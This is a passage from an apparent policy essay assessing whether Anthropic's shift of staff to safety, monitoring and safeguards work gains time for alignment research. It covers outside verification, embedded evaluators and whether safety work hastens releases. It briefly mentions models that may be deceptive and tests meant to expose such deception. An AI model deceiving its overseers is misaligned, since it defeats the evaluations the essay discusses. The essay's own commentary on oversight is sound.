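Anthropic has given the most detail about how it uses the time. UA.News reports that dozens of its capabilities engineers have moved to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so the transfers could roughly double that number, though they include compliance and security staff whom Glass.ai may not have counted. Anthropic also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

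This is decent evidence that the company moved people, but weaker evidence that it gained time for alignment research. Most of the concrete results so far concern security. Fixing security issues matters a great deal because it makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is deceptive. The number of people who return to capability research after January will also matter.

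Outsiders can't easily check any of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company decides when it has done enough safety work. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The delay probably happened, because Anthropic also described it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But nobody has to verify that the staff who moved are doing safety research.

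Embedded evaluators could do that, and METR has begun work at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for Superalignment, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's promises alone.

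### Does safety research speed up deployment?

A company can sell a product sooner if researchers make it safe enough to release. Anthropic, for example, is holding back the general release of some newer models until it improves its filters for detecting misuse, so work on those filters also brings the release closer. The automated work on Opus 4.8 could also speed up releases. It needed only about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure.

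Whether it is bad for safety research to help a company release a model depends on what the company would have done without it. If it would have released the model anyway, the research makes the product safer. If it would have waited, people get the product earlier, which is fine if the safeguards work but dangerous if they only appear to. Safeguards can also increase total harm by making a product acceptable to more people. If a safeguard halves the harm per use but triples the number of uses, total harm rises by 50%.

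The objection applies to whole companies too. Amodei says that Anthropic has more influence over its competitors when it is in the lead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's lead encourages other developers to race towards more powerful AI while copying safety practices that he considers inadequate. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic, so its record can't show who is right.

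Safety research can delay deployment as well as hasten it. Better filters give a company a reason to release its model, but a test that exposes deception gives it a reason to wait. Funders who worry about speeding up the industry can put more of their money into such tests and into checking safeguards that companies already claim to have, because companies have less commercial reason to pay for that work themselves.
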